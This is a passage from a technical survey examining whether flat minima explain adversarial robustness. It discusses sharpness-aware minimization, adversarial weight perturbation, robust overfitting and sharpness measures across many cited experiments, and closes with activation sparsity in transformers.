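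Even the local claim depends on defining robustness by the loss. After a small rise in loss, the predicted label stays correct if the probability of the correct class remains above one half. But scaling can widen the basin up to the decision boundary without moving the boundary, so a wide basin may only mean that the network is very confident. Comparing sharpness across networks makes sense only after accounting for confidence and for how quickly the features respond to changes in the image.

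A comparison with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 supports this reading. Walter and colleagues trained it against L-infinity attacks of 8/255 and repeated the scaling experiment with an L2 budget of 0.5. Its basins were about 20 times wider than those of the ordinary network, but its Hessian trace was similar, at about 1.0 compared with 0.6, which made the more robust network slightly sharper by that measure. It was also less confident, which by itself would raise the trace. Walter and colleagues conclude that a useful measure would have to separate the stability of the features from the confidence of the final layer, and they leave developing one to future work.

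## Sharpness-aware minimization without adversarial training

Rescaling the last layer makes a network flatter without changing its predictions, so it can't show whether flat networks are harder to fool. Training a network to be flat is a better test, because it can change the function the network learns. The usual method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* to improve accuracy on new data. Other researchers later trained networks with SAM on clean images only and then attacked them.

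### One SAM update

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights w. SAM lowers the highest loss within a radius ρ of them:

minimize over w: the maximum of L(w + v) over all weight changes v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ.

Foret and colleagues motivate this by proving that, under some technical conditions, the loss on new data is very likely to be at most this worst-case training loss plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ².

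Finding the true maximum would take too long, so SAM approximates it. For each batch of training examples, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at w.
2. Move uphill to w + ρg/‖g‖. If the loss were a straight slope, this would be the worst point within the radius.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary downhill step, using the second gradient.

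Each update needs two gradient computations, so it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. The exact derivative of the objective also contains a Hessian term, which Foret and colleagues drop to save time. In an initial experiment, keeping the term made the results worse. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) describes versions that take several uphill steps instead of one.

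SAM's radius ρ limits the length of the change to all the weights together. With ρ = 0, SAM is ordinary training. Foret and colleagues tried radii from 0.01 to 0.5 and found that 0.05 was a solid default. A change of length 0.05, spread evenly over the roughly 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, moves each weight by about 0.000015.

The two-weight network from the earlier sections, f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), illustrates one SAM update. Its target at x = 1 is again 1. With weights (2, 0.55), the output is 1.1 and the gradient is (0.055, 0.2). With ρ = 0.1, SAM moves uphill to (2.027, 0.646), where the output is 1.31, and computes a second gradient there. The table compares a step using each gradient, with a learning rate of 0.1.

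| | Ordinary step | SAM step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient used | (0.055, 0.200) | (0.200, 0.628) |
| New weights | (1.995, 0.530) | (1.980, 0.487) |
| New output | 1.057 | 0.965 |
| w₁² − w₂² (3.698 before the step) | 3.697 | 3.683 |

All positive weights whose product is 1 fit the example perfectly, and the flattest such pair is (1, 1), where w₁² − w₂² is zero. The ordinary step reduces this difference by about 0.01%, and the SAM step reduces it by about 0.4%, so over thousands of steps SAM moves the weights towards (1, 1). The Hessian trace is 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and only 2 at (1, 1), but both pairs compute the same function and are therefore equally vulnerable to attacks. Some of the flatness that SAM finds in real networks may also have no effect on their vulnerability.

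SAM finds flatter minima by the raw measure. Foret and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and found a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. SAM also reduced the ImageNet error of a ResNet-152 trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) from 20.3% to 18.5%.

It is less clear that lower sharpness causes the better accuracy. SAM computes its uphill direction from the gradient on one batch, and *Preconditioned Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports a signal-to-noise ratio of around 0.01 for that gradient with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The direction can therefore be far from the one that most increases the loss on the whole training set. Yet Foret and colleagues got better generalization when they computed the direction from fewer examples at a time, which makes it even noisier.

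### From perturbed weights to perturbed features

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) suggested in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* that SAM could be a lower-compute substitute for adversarial training. All three also worked on a longer follow-up, *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024).

Wei and colleagues start from a layer that computes features Wx from its input x. Adversarial training changes the input to x + d, so the features become Wx + Wd. SAM changes the weights to W + E, so the features become Wx + Ex. Either way, the later layers receive shifted features and have to learn to classify them correctly. Wei and colleagues conclude that SAM is an implicit and milder form of adversarial training.

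The comparison leaves out how much W can amplify an attack. Suppose W stretches some input direction a hundredfold. An input change of length 0.1 in that direction then shifts the features by 10, and later layers that tolerate only shifts of up to length 1 offer no protection. The factor ‖W₁‖ in Ma and Ying's first-layer inequality accounts for this amplification. Adversarial training also computes a separate d for each image, whereas SAM normally applies one E to a whole batch. Zhang and colleagues write SAM's objective with a separate worst weight change for each example, which makes the two methods look more alike than they are in practice.

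Both papers support the argument with a simple linear classifier. The label is +1 or −1. One robust feature equals the label with probability p, and a small attack cannot change its sign. Each of n weak features is the label times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. With the weights on the weak features fixed at 1, the most accurate classifier gives the robust feature the weight

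w* = ln(p/(1 − p)) / 2η.

Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget ε < η replaces η in this formula with η − ε, so a budget of η/2 doubles the weight. For SAM, Wei and colleagues perturb only the weight on the robust feature. Accuracy falls more slowly above w* than below it, so the weight with the best worst-case accuracy is slightly higher than w*. They calculate it as about w*(1 + ⅔ρ²).

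The published formula gets the direction of SAM's effect right but overstates its size. The sum of n noisy features contributes a factor of exp(−w²/2n), which both proofs replace with exp(−w²). Restoring the original factor gives a weight of w*(1 + ρ²/3n) for small ρ. With 100 weak features and a radius of 0.1, SAM raises the weight by about 0.003%, compared with 0.7% in the published formula. The model therefore predicts almost no benefit from SAM, and any gains in real networks need another explanation.

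### Accuracy under small attacks

Wei and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They attacked it with ten steps of PGD and averaged three runs. These are their CIFAR-10 results, in percent:

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity 1/255 | L-infinity 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6 | 45.1 | 9.4 |
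| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 95.5 | 48.9 | 10.2 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 |
| Adversarial, L2 16/255 | 94.5 | 82.2 | 61.7 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 1/255 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 75.5 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 8/255 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 |

SAM improved robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. Wei and colleagues emphasize this advantage because adversarial training with the usual perturbation size lost about ten points on clean images. But adversarial training with a very small L2 budget lost only 0.1 points and did far better under attack than SAM with any of the three radii. The trade-off was clearer on CIFAR-100, where the same light adversarial training reached 74.8% on clean images and 52.8% under attack at 1/255, while SAM with ρ = 0.4 reached 78.7% and 28.3%. SAM also needed about a fifth as much computation.

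Testing with PGD alone cannot rule out gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues also used AutoAttack, and *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes its results as unlikely to reflect masking. The next table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent. The CIFAR tests used an L2 budget of 32/255, or about 0.125.

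| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SGD) | 94.5 / 31.7 | 76.5 / 11.4 | 57.4 / 2.5 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 / 51.8 | 78.7 / 25.4 | 57.9 / 10.3 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 8/255 | 84.5 / 79.5 | 58.3 / 52.4 | 32.3 / 27.7 |
| Adversarial, L2 128/255 | 89.2 / 84.8 | 64.2 / 57.5 | 41.6 / 32.8 |

On CIFAR-10, SAM's advantage over SGD was 20 points under AutoAttack, slightly more than the 17 points under PGD with the same budget. If this advantage came mainly from SAM making gradients less useful to PGD, it should have been smaller under AutoAttack.

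Zhang and colleagues open with a larger increase, from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, but the lower figure comes from the Adam optimizer. SGD without SAM reached 11.4%, so switching optimizers accounts for about a third of the increase.

The gain also depends on the architecture. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, SAM added 11.9 points under AutoAttack for PreActResNet-18, but only 2.4 for the larger WideResNet-28-10 and 2.9 for DeiT, a vision transformer. These results suggest that the gain may not grow with scale.

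Zhang and colleagues found smaller improvements outside image classification. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then attacked it by swapping words. SAM lowered one attack's success rate from 22.7% to 17.1% and another's from 84.1% to 74.5%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 84.5%. For image segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, SAM raised the overlap score under an L-infinity attack of 1/255 from 37.7 to at most 40.4. Adversarial training with perturbations of that size raised it to 50.2 but lowered the score on clean images from 66.9 to 50.8.

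SAM did not help with ordinary image corruptions such as fog and snow. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SGD reached 34.9% accuracy and SAM with ρ = 0.3 reached 32.6%. Both figures are far below the 58.6% that Mason-Williams and colleagues measured for a plain ResNet-18 with lower clean accuracy, so the two groups' tests may have differed considerably.

### Larger attacks and larger radii

The standard CIFAR-10 test uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which neither paper includes in its main comparisons. Any change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a network's true robust accuracy cannot be higher at 8/255 than at 2/255. For SAM with ρ = 0.4, the results at 2/255 therefore mean that accuracy at 8/255 is at most 15.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.5% on CIFAR-100. The actual values are probably close to zero, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 already fell from 56.1% to 15.6% when the budget rose from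 1/255 to 2/255. The network adversarially trained at 8/255 lost only three points over the same range.

Robustness generally grows with the SAM radius. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 19.6% at ρ = 0.1 to 30.1% at ρ = 0.5. Clean accuracy peaked at 78.8% and fell to 77.8% by ρ = 0.5, still above the 76.5% of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy at ρ = 0.5 had fallen back to SGD's 94.5%, so a larger radius might well push it below SGD's. These radii are all well above the default of 0.05.

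The shape of the trend on CIFAR-10 is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues give two different AutoAttack results for ρ = 0.3, 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another. The first would put ρ = 0.3 below ρ = 0.4 and the second above it. Results for ordinary training also differ between the two papers. Under ten-step PGD with an L2 budget of 32/255, the same architecture scored 51.7% in the 2023 paper and 41.5% in the 2024 paper. Differences of a few points between settings therefore don't mean much here.

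Adaptive SAM, which lets larger weights change more, gave smaller gains. Its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 ranged from 39.9% to 44.2% for radii ρ from 0.3 to 0.5, compared with up to 58.4% for ordinary SAM. The same ρ allows a different amount of weight change in the two methods, so these results don't show that scale-invariant flatness matters less for robustness. A fair test would have to tune each method's radius separately.

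### Flatness, confidence or smaller slopes

A robustness gain that grows with the radius is good evidence that SAM causes it, but not that flatness does. For a small radius, the loss that SAM minimizes is approximately

L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖.

SAM lowers the loss and also penalizes the length of the weight gradient. For one example under cross-entropy, that gradient is the error in the predicted probabilities times the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. A network can shrink this product by making its scores less sensitive to its weights, which by the first-layer inequality also tends to limit their sensitivity to the input. It can also shrink the product by becoming more confident. Doubling a two-class margin from 2 to 4 cuts the error in the predicted probability from 0.119 to 0.018. If the network does this by doubling its last-layer weights, the derivatives at most double,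 so the gradient shrinks to less than a third of its length.

Greater confidence alone can't explain the AutoAttack results, because AutoAttack counts changed labels and scaling up a network's scores doesn't change any labels. SAM must have moved the decision boundary further from many of the images. That can happen because the correct class's score has a larger lead over the others, or because that lead shrinks more slowly as the image changes. Wei and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues vary the radius in their comparisons, but they don't separate these causes or match the networks for confidence. SAM could flatten minima partly by raising confidence, and improve robustness by making the lead shrink more slowly. Flatness and robustness would then increase together without one causing the other.

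Some evidence suggests that slopes matter. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* reports that, in five CIFAR-10 ResNets, when the features entering the last layer moved by 0.1% of their length in the steepest direction, the slope term in the loss was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term that Walter and colleagues' bound retains. SAM's benefit with mislabelled training data may also come from something other than flatness. Foret and colleagues randomly changed 80% of CIFAR-10's training labels and got a test accuracy of 77.9% with SAM, compared with 26.2% for SGD. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Baek and colleagues (2024) that attributes this kind of benefit to SAM's effect on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs.

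### Robust features or fewer blind spots

Wei et al. and Zhang et al. both believe that SAM trains networks to rely on robust features, meaning patterns that still predict the label under small attacks. Crawford, Khanna et al. (2026) disagree in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They distinguish attacks that alter fragile but predictive patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit flaws specific to one set of trained weights. They report that SAM protects specifically against the bugs.

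To tell the two apart, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. They compare the copies' average output on the original image with that on the attacked image, and divide the difference by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the attack changed something the copies also rely on, while an attack with a value near 0 is a bug because it fooled only its target.

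Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial examples designed not to fool other networks ("bugs") are fragile. They made one set of bugs and another set of adversarial examples with ordinary PGD, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. About 86% of the bugs went back to the original label, while about 95% of the ordinary examples kept the attacker's chosen label.

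Against a ResNet-50 trained normally on CIFAR-10, many successful small-budget attacks were bugs, while most larger-budget attacks altered predictive patterns. If SAM mainly removes bugs, it should help against the smallest attacks and stop helping once attacks get slightly larger, which fits the steep drop between 1/255 and 2/255 in Wei and colleagues' results. Adversarial training protected against small-budget bugs too, but it also raised the budget an attacker needed to alter the predictive patterns, to about 32/255 on CIFAR-10.

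The classification depends on the assumption that networks trained from different starting points learn the same patterns. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail for some architectures and datasets, and that bugs and pattern-based attacks probably lie on a continuum. A low score could also mean that the attacked network had learned a real pattern its four copies missed.

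## Flatness of the adversarial loss in adversarially trained networks

SAM leaves a network with little robustness at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, so defending against attacks of that size still takes adversarial training. For adversarially trained networks, researchers study the flatness of the adversarial loss rather than the loss on clean images. They change the weights slightly, attack the images again, and record how much the loss on the attacked images rises. They repeat the attack because an image that fools one network may not fool a slightly different one.

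Flatness in the clean loss is a poor guide to flatness in the adversarial loss. The two-weight network from the earlier sections fits its example, x = 1 with target 1, perfectly at weights (1, 1). If an attacker can move x by up to 0.1, the output can be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, and the adversarial loss is 0.005. Raising w₂ by 0.01 increases the clean loss by 0.00005 and the adversarial loss by about 0.0012, 23 times as much. The clean loss has zero slope at its minimum, but the adversarial loss has a kink there because the worst attack switches from lowering x to raising x as the product of the weights rises past 1.

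### How attacks sharpen the loss

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, show that such kinks depend on the kind of attack. They begin with a linear classifier for two classes, where the worst attack has an exact formula. An L-infinity attack moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's weight. If a weight passes through zero, the attack on its pixel jumps from one end of the range to the other, and the gradient of the loss jumps too. An L2 attack always points against the weight vector θ, so it turns gradually as the weights change, and the loss stays smooth as long as θ stays away from zero.

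But even an L2 attack adds curvature. With a budget of ε, it reduces the correct class's lead by ε‖θ‖. This term adds a curvature of (1 − p)ε/‖θ‖ to the loss in every direction perpendicular to θ, where p is the probability of the correct class under attack. The clean loss on a single example is completely flat in most of those directions.

The analysis by Kanai and colleagues implies that, in deep networks, flattening the loss with respect to the input can make it less smooth with respect to the weights. If the worst attack lies inside the allowed region, it sits at a peak of the loss. When that peak is broad, a small change to the weights can move the worst attack a long way, so the gradient changes quickly. They suggest this might explain why adversarial training is harder than ordinary training. Their results are upper limits on how fast the gradient can change, so they show that adversarial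 training can sharpen the loss, but not that it always does. Yamada and colleagues also studied the flatness of the adversarial loss, in logistic regression.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off even after a network fits its training set perfectly. But in adversarial training, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that after a certain point the adversarial loss keeps falling on training images but rises on test images. They call this robust overfitting.

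On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. The same rise occurred with L2 attacks and with every learning-rate schedule tested.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point where robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched the published 43.4% error of TRADES, a variant that penalizes differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. TRADES also overfitted if training continued. Rice and colleagues found that weight penalties and stronger data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Other researchers have tried sparse training, which the section on pruned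 networks covers.

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, measured the robust generalization gap of a PreActResNet-18. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, the network classified 84% of attacked training images correctly but only 43% of attacked test images, a gap of 41 points. In ordinary training, the corresponding gap on clean images is below 10 points.

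A network can reach a low adversarial loss on the training set without overfitting. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) construct infinitely many classifiers that have almost no adversarial training error and still do well on new data under attack. Their proof requires, among other conditions, that the classes be well separated relative to the attack budget. Some robust generalization gap remains even when these conditions hold.

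### Measuring flatness under attack

Wu and colleagues plotted the adversarial loss along random directions in weight space at different stages of training. The curves were flat before robust accuracy peaked and became sharper as the gap grew. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, replaced the plots with two numerical measures. If R(w) is the adversarial loss at weights w, they are:

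- average-case sharpness: the mean of R(w + v) − R(w) over random weight changes v;
- worst-case sharpness: the largest value of R(w + v) − R(w) that an attack on images and weights together can find.

The change to each layer's weights can be at most a fixed fraction ξ of their norm. Stutz and colleagues used ξ = 0.5 for random changes but only 0.00075 for the worst-case search, because the loss rises very quickly in the worst directions.

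This relative limit makes the measures insensitive to rescaling whole layers. To check this, Stutz and colleagues rescaled the convolutional weights of a ResNet-18 whose normalization layers cancel such scaling. Halving the weights raised the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 1,990 to 7,936, and doubling them lowered it to 505, while worst-case sharpness stayed between 6.48 and 6.50. As with relative sharpness, rescaling individual neurons can still change both measures.

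They then compared plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with many alternatives, including extra unlabelled images, different activation functions, stronger weight decay, TRADES, and methods designed specifically to find flat minima. The table below shows seven of them. Errors are the percentage of attacked images misclassified under AutoAttack at 8/255, and every column except the last describes the network at the end of training.

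| Training | Test error | Training error | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Test error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9 | 43.2 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3 | 43.1 | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6 |
| TRADES | 56.7 | 15.8 | 0.57 | 2.25 | 53.4 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | 46.1 | 0.28 | 1.80 | 56.9 |
| SiLU activation function | 60.0 | 5.6 | 1.71 | 4.20 | 53.7 |
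| Label smoothing | 61.2 | 8.0 | 0.65 | 2.72 | 54.0 |
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8 | 10.7 | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6 |

Across all the trained networks, average-case sharpness of the adversarial loss had a correlation of 0.85 with the adversarial loss on test images. The correlation was only 0.54 for worst-case sharpness, and retraining the same baseline changed its worst-case sharpness from 6.49 to 5.1. Average-case sharpness of the clean loss had a correlation of 0.27 with the adversarial test loss, so the strength of the link depends on which loss is used to measure sharpness.

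Their measurements also show why early stopping gives flatter weights. In plain adversarial training, sharpness began to rise when the test loss did, shortly after the learning rate was first cut, at epoch 60. Stopping near that epoch therefore keeps weights from before the rise. Early stopping gave flatter weights in every network whose robustness it improved.

The correlation of 0.85 is weaker evidence about misclassification. When plain adversarial training overfits, the adversarial test loss reaches about 4, well above the loss of 2.3 for a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability. In that range, a network can lower its loss by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without classifying more images correctly. Label smoothing, which discourages confident predictions, nearly halved average-case sharpness but lowered the test error by only 1.6 points.

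Published errors also split 19 methods into two groups, with the ten lowest-error methods all having an average-case sharpness below 0.6 and the other nine all above 0.6. But the rank correlation between sharpness and test error is only about 0.07 within the lower-error group and about −0.4 within the other, where sharper networks tend to have slightly lower errors. Nine of the ten flatter networks misclassify at least 30% of attacked training images, whereas none of the nine sharper ones misclassifies more than 21%. Much of the relationship between sharpness and test error may therefore come from how closely each network fits its attacked training images.

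### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues went beyond correlations and trained networks to have a flat adversarial loss. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), is essentially SAM on attacked images. For each batch, it attacks the images with ten steps of PGD, then performs a SAM update using those attacked images for both gradients. Instead of SAM's single radius ρ, AWP limits each layer's uphill move to a fraction γ of the norm of that layer's weights, typically 0.005. The extra gradient computation adds only about 8% to the training time, because the ten-step attack takes up most of it.

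The next table gives the percentage accuracy of WideResNets on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, measured at the best point in training. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified images, and RST adds unlabelled images to TRADES.

| Training | Without AWP | With AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 53.1 | 56.2 |
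| MART | 51.1 | 54.2 |
| Pretraining on other images | 54.9 | 57.4 |
| RST | 59.5 | 60.1 |

AWP improved all five, by 0.5 to 3.1 points. Because these gains hold under AutoAttack, gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points, rising in three cases and falling in two.

Random weight changes were much less effective. They flattened the adversarial loss only when they were at least 60% as large as the weights, and such large changes made training so difficult that robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

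### A comparison of 1,344 networks

If flatness explains robust generalization, it should predict the gap between training and test robustness across many ways of training. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested this with 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the architecture, training method (ordinary training, plain adversarial training, TRADES or MART), number of attack steps, optimizer (SGD or AWP), batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping.

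They computed a range of measures for every network on the training images, then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the networks' ranking on each measure with their ranking by robust generalization gap. In the table, a positive value for a sharpness measure means that flatter networks had smaller gaps. The second column averages the correlations within each training method. The last two columns repeat the analysis for networks with an adversarial training loss of at most 1.5, which removes those that never became robust.

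| Measure | All networks | Training method fixed | Loss at most 1.5 | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, clean images | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| The same, relative to weight size | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.29 | −0.28 |
| Worst-case sharpness, attacked images | −0.22 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Average-case sharpness from Stutz and colleagues | −0.36 | −0.24 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
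| Sensitivity of robust error to random weight noise | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial loss on training images | −0.78 | −0.58 | −0.76 | −0.77 |
| Input gradient on clean images | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.63 | −0.69 |

Most sharpness measures predicted the gap poorly or in the wrong direction, even when the training method was held fixed. Kim and colleagues conclude that sharper networks can have smaller gaps. The results also varied widely between training setups, so none of the measures is reliable in all of them.

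The exception is sensitivity to random noise, calculated as 1/σ, where σ is the largest amount of noise that raises the error on attacked images by less than ten points. By this formula, higher values indicate a sharper loss, although the paper's text describes them as flatter. Kim and colleagues attribute the high correlation of 0.59 to the measure separating robust from non-robust networks. A network without adversarial training misclassifies nearly every attacked image in both the training and test sets, so there is almost no gap between the two. Its error also has little room to rise, which makes it look flat. The correlation falls to 0.26 when the restriction on the loss removes such networks.

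Confidence probably explains some of the negative correlations. A network that overfits becomes very confident on its training images, which makes the clean loss look flat while the gap grows. In line with this, worst-case sharpness on clean images had a negative correlation in networks trained without early stopping, but almost none in networks trained with early stopping.

The strongest predictor, adversarial loss on training images, is almost part of the gap itself, because a network that fits its attacked training images better can drop more in performance on the test set. The input gradient is more informative. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with similar adversarial training losses, it remained the best predictor, with a correlation of −0.35. Surprisingly, networks with larger input gradients had smaller gaps, even though they are more sensitive to very small changes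 in the image.

These results conflict with those of Stutz and colleagues less than they seem to, because that study mainly predicted the adversarial loss on test images, not the gap. When Kim and colleagues used test robust accuracy as the target, its correlation with the average-case measure was −0.42, both overall and with the training method fixed, so flatter networks tended to be more robust. But its correlation with worst-case sharpness of the clean loss, measured relative to weight size, was 0.33, so by that measure sharper networks tended to be more robust. Stutz and colleagues also found smaller gaps in flatter networks, but they measured the gap in loss instead of accuracy and included only adversarially trained networks.

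Kim and colleagues attacked their networks with ten-step PGD because AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on six GPUs. In a check on 30 public models, PGD and AutoAttack gave almost proportional gaps for 28 of them.

Later work still treats the question as open. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) proposes a new measure and describes finding a reliable one as difficult. *Position* (2025), which is about deep networks in general, argues that many generalization measures are fragile. A good measure should be stable under modest changes to a network's size, optimizer or stopping time, because these changes barely affect how well the network generalizes.

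### A smaller gap or more robustness

Test robustness equals training robustness minus the gap between the two, so flattening the loss improves test robustness only if it narrows the gap by more than it lowers training robustness. The networks without adversarial training have a small gap but are not robust, because their training robustness is also low.

Wu and colleagues note that early stopping gave the flattest adversarial loss and the smallest gap between training and test robustness of the methods in their first comparison. It did not give the highest test robustness, because training robustness had reached only about 60%. Raising AWP's γ to 0.02 flattened the loss further and narrowed the gap again, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

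Their theoretical argument also concerns only the gap. It uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the expected error on new data to the sum of the training error, the rise in training error under random weight noise, and a term that depends on the size of the noise relative to the weights. Flatness reduces the second term but not the training error. The last term is also too large for the bound to guarantee anything about a typical network. With 11 million weights and noise of 0.5% of their total size, it is well above 1, the highest possible error rate.

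Most of AWP's benefit seems to come from preventing robust overfitting. For a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7%, but it raised the best robust accuracy during training only from 52.8% to 55.4%, about a quarter as much. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also attributes AWP's gain mainly to less overfitting. It reports that small weight perturbations slightly raised the best robust accuracy during training, while large ones lowered it significantly, likely because the network has to use capacity to resist weight changes.

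Early stopping also shrinks the differences between methods in Stutz and colleagues' experiments. They divided the methods into three groups by final test error. The most robust group had an average error of 54.3% and the least robust 61.0%, but with early stopping these averages fell to 53.6% and 54.4%. Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat minima by averaging over nearby weights, had the lowest average-case sharpness in their summary. It beat plain adversarial training by 4.2 points at the end of training but did 2.3 points worse when both used early stopping. They tested on only 1,000 images, so a difference of that size could partly be chance.

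## Why most neurons are inactive in trained networks

Activation sparsity appears in ordinary training, without the special training that adversarial robustness usually requires. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, measured it in transformers, which alternate attention layers with small two-layer networks called MLP blocks. They counted how many neurons inside each MLP block gave a non-zero output on a given input.

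In T5-Base, a language model with ReLU neurons, about 50% of the neurons are active at the start of training, because random weights make a neuron's pre-activation (the weighted sum that goes into its activation function) equally likely to be positive or negative. By the end of training, an average of 2.7% are active, ranging from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers. Each block has 3,072 neurons, so about 83 are active for a typical token (a word or piece of a word). In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, 6.3% are active. Vision transformers normally use a smooth activation function called GELU, but Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU to get exact zeros, which lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

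Other architectures were less sparse. ResNets had more than 10% of their neurons active in every layer, and one type of block in MLP-Mixer, an image classifier without attention, had more than 50% active.

The inactive neurons are still used on some inputs. Li and colleagues ran a trained T5 on 409,600 tokens and found that every neuron in its first layer fired at least occasionally, but about 93.5% fired on fewer than 10% of the tokens.

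Larger models had a smaller share of active neurons. In a 32-layer T5, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active, while shallower versions stayed above 1% in every layer. Widening the blocks also lowered the share but raised the number of active neurons.

### Random labels and random images

Sparsity might simply reflect structure in the data. To test this, Li and colleagues trained the vision transformer on altered versions of ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million labelled photographs:

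- With random labels on up to 70% of the images, the share of active neurons fell. With all labels random, early layers became sparser and later ones denser, but every layer stayed below 10%.
- With random pixels in place of the photographs, every layer again stayed below 10%.
- With an unlimited supply of random images and random labels, some middle layers rose to between 10% and 20%.

All these figures are far below the initial 50%, so sparsity does not require meaningful labels or natural images. It also does not require the network to fit its training data. In the third experiment, no pair was repeated, so the best possible prediction was to give every class the same probability. Neurons that respond to the image can only add error to that prediction, which may be why training makes many of them inactive.

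Li and colleagues conclude that sparsity probably comes from the training process. Their experiments support this by ruling out other explanations, but they don't identify the mechanism.

### Sparsity and random noise

Li and colleagues also tested whether making a network sparser improves its robustness. Their Top-128 transformer keeps the 128 largest activations in each MLP block and sets the rest to zero. In a separate experiment, they added a penalty on the total size of the activations. The table shows results on ImageNet-1k in percent.

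| | Ordinary | Top-128 | Penalty 0.001 | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active neurons | 5.7 | at most 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Clean accuracy | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.2 |
| Accuracy with Gaussian noise | 39.5 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 40.3 |
| Accuracy with impulse noise | 37.4 | 40.1 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 38.0 |

When 80% of the training labels were randomized, Top-128 was also more accurate than the ordinary transformer, at 30.8% compared with 25.4%.

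These tests use random noise instead of noise chosen to fool the network, so none of them is an adversarial attack. *How Can We Be So Dense?* (2019) found that sparse representations resist random noise, so it has the same limit.

The gains also don't track sparsity closely. The lightest penalty barely changed the share of active neurons but added 2.9 points under Gaussian noise. The heaviest penalty reduced the share to 1.6% but added only 0.7 points. The penalty may therefore help in some way other than by making neurons inactive.

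### The first training step

Li and colleagues' own explanation concerns the start of training. Suppose the last layer multiplies the output of each ReLU neuron j by a vector of outgoing weights vⱼ and adds the results. With the squared error and a target y, the derivative of the loss with respect to an active neuron's pre-activation pᵢ is

Σⱼ ReLU(pⱼ)⟨vⱼ, vᵢ⟩ − ⟨y, vᵢ⟩,

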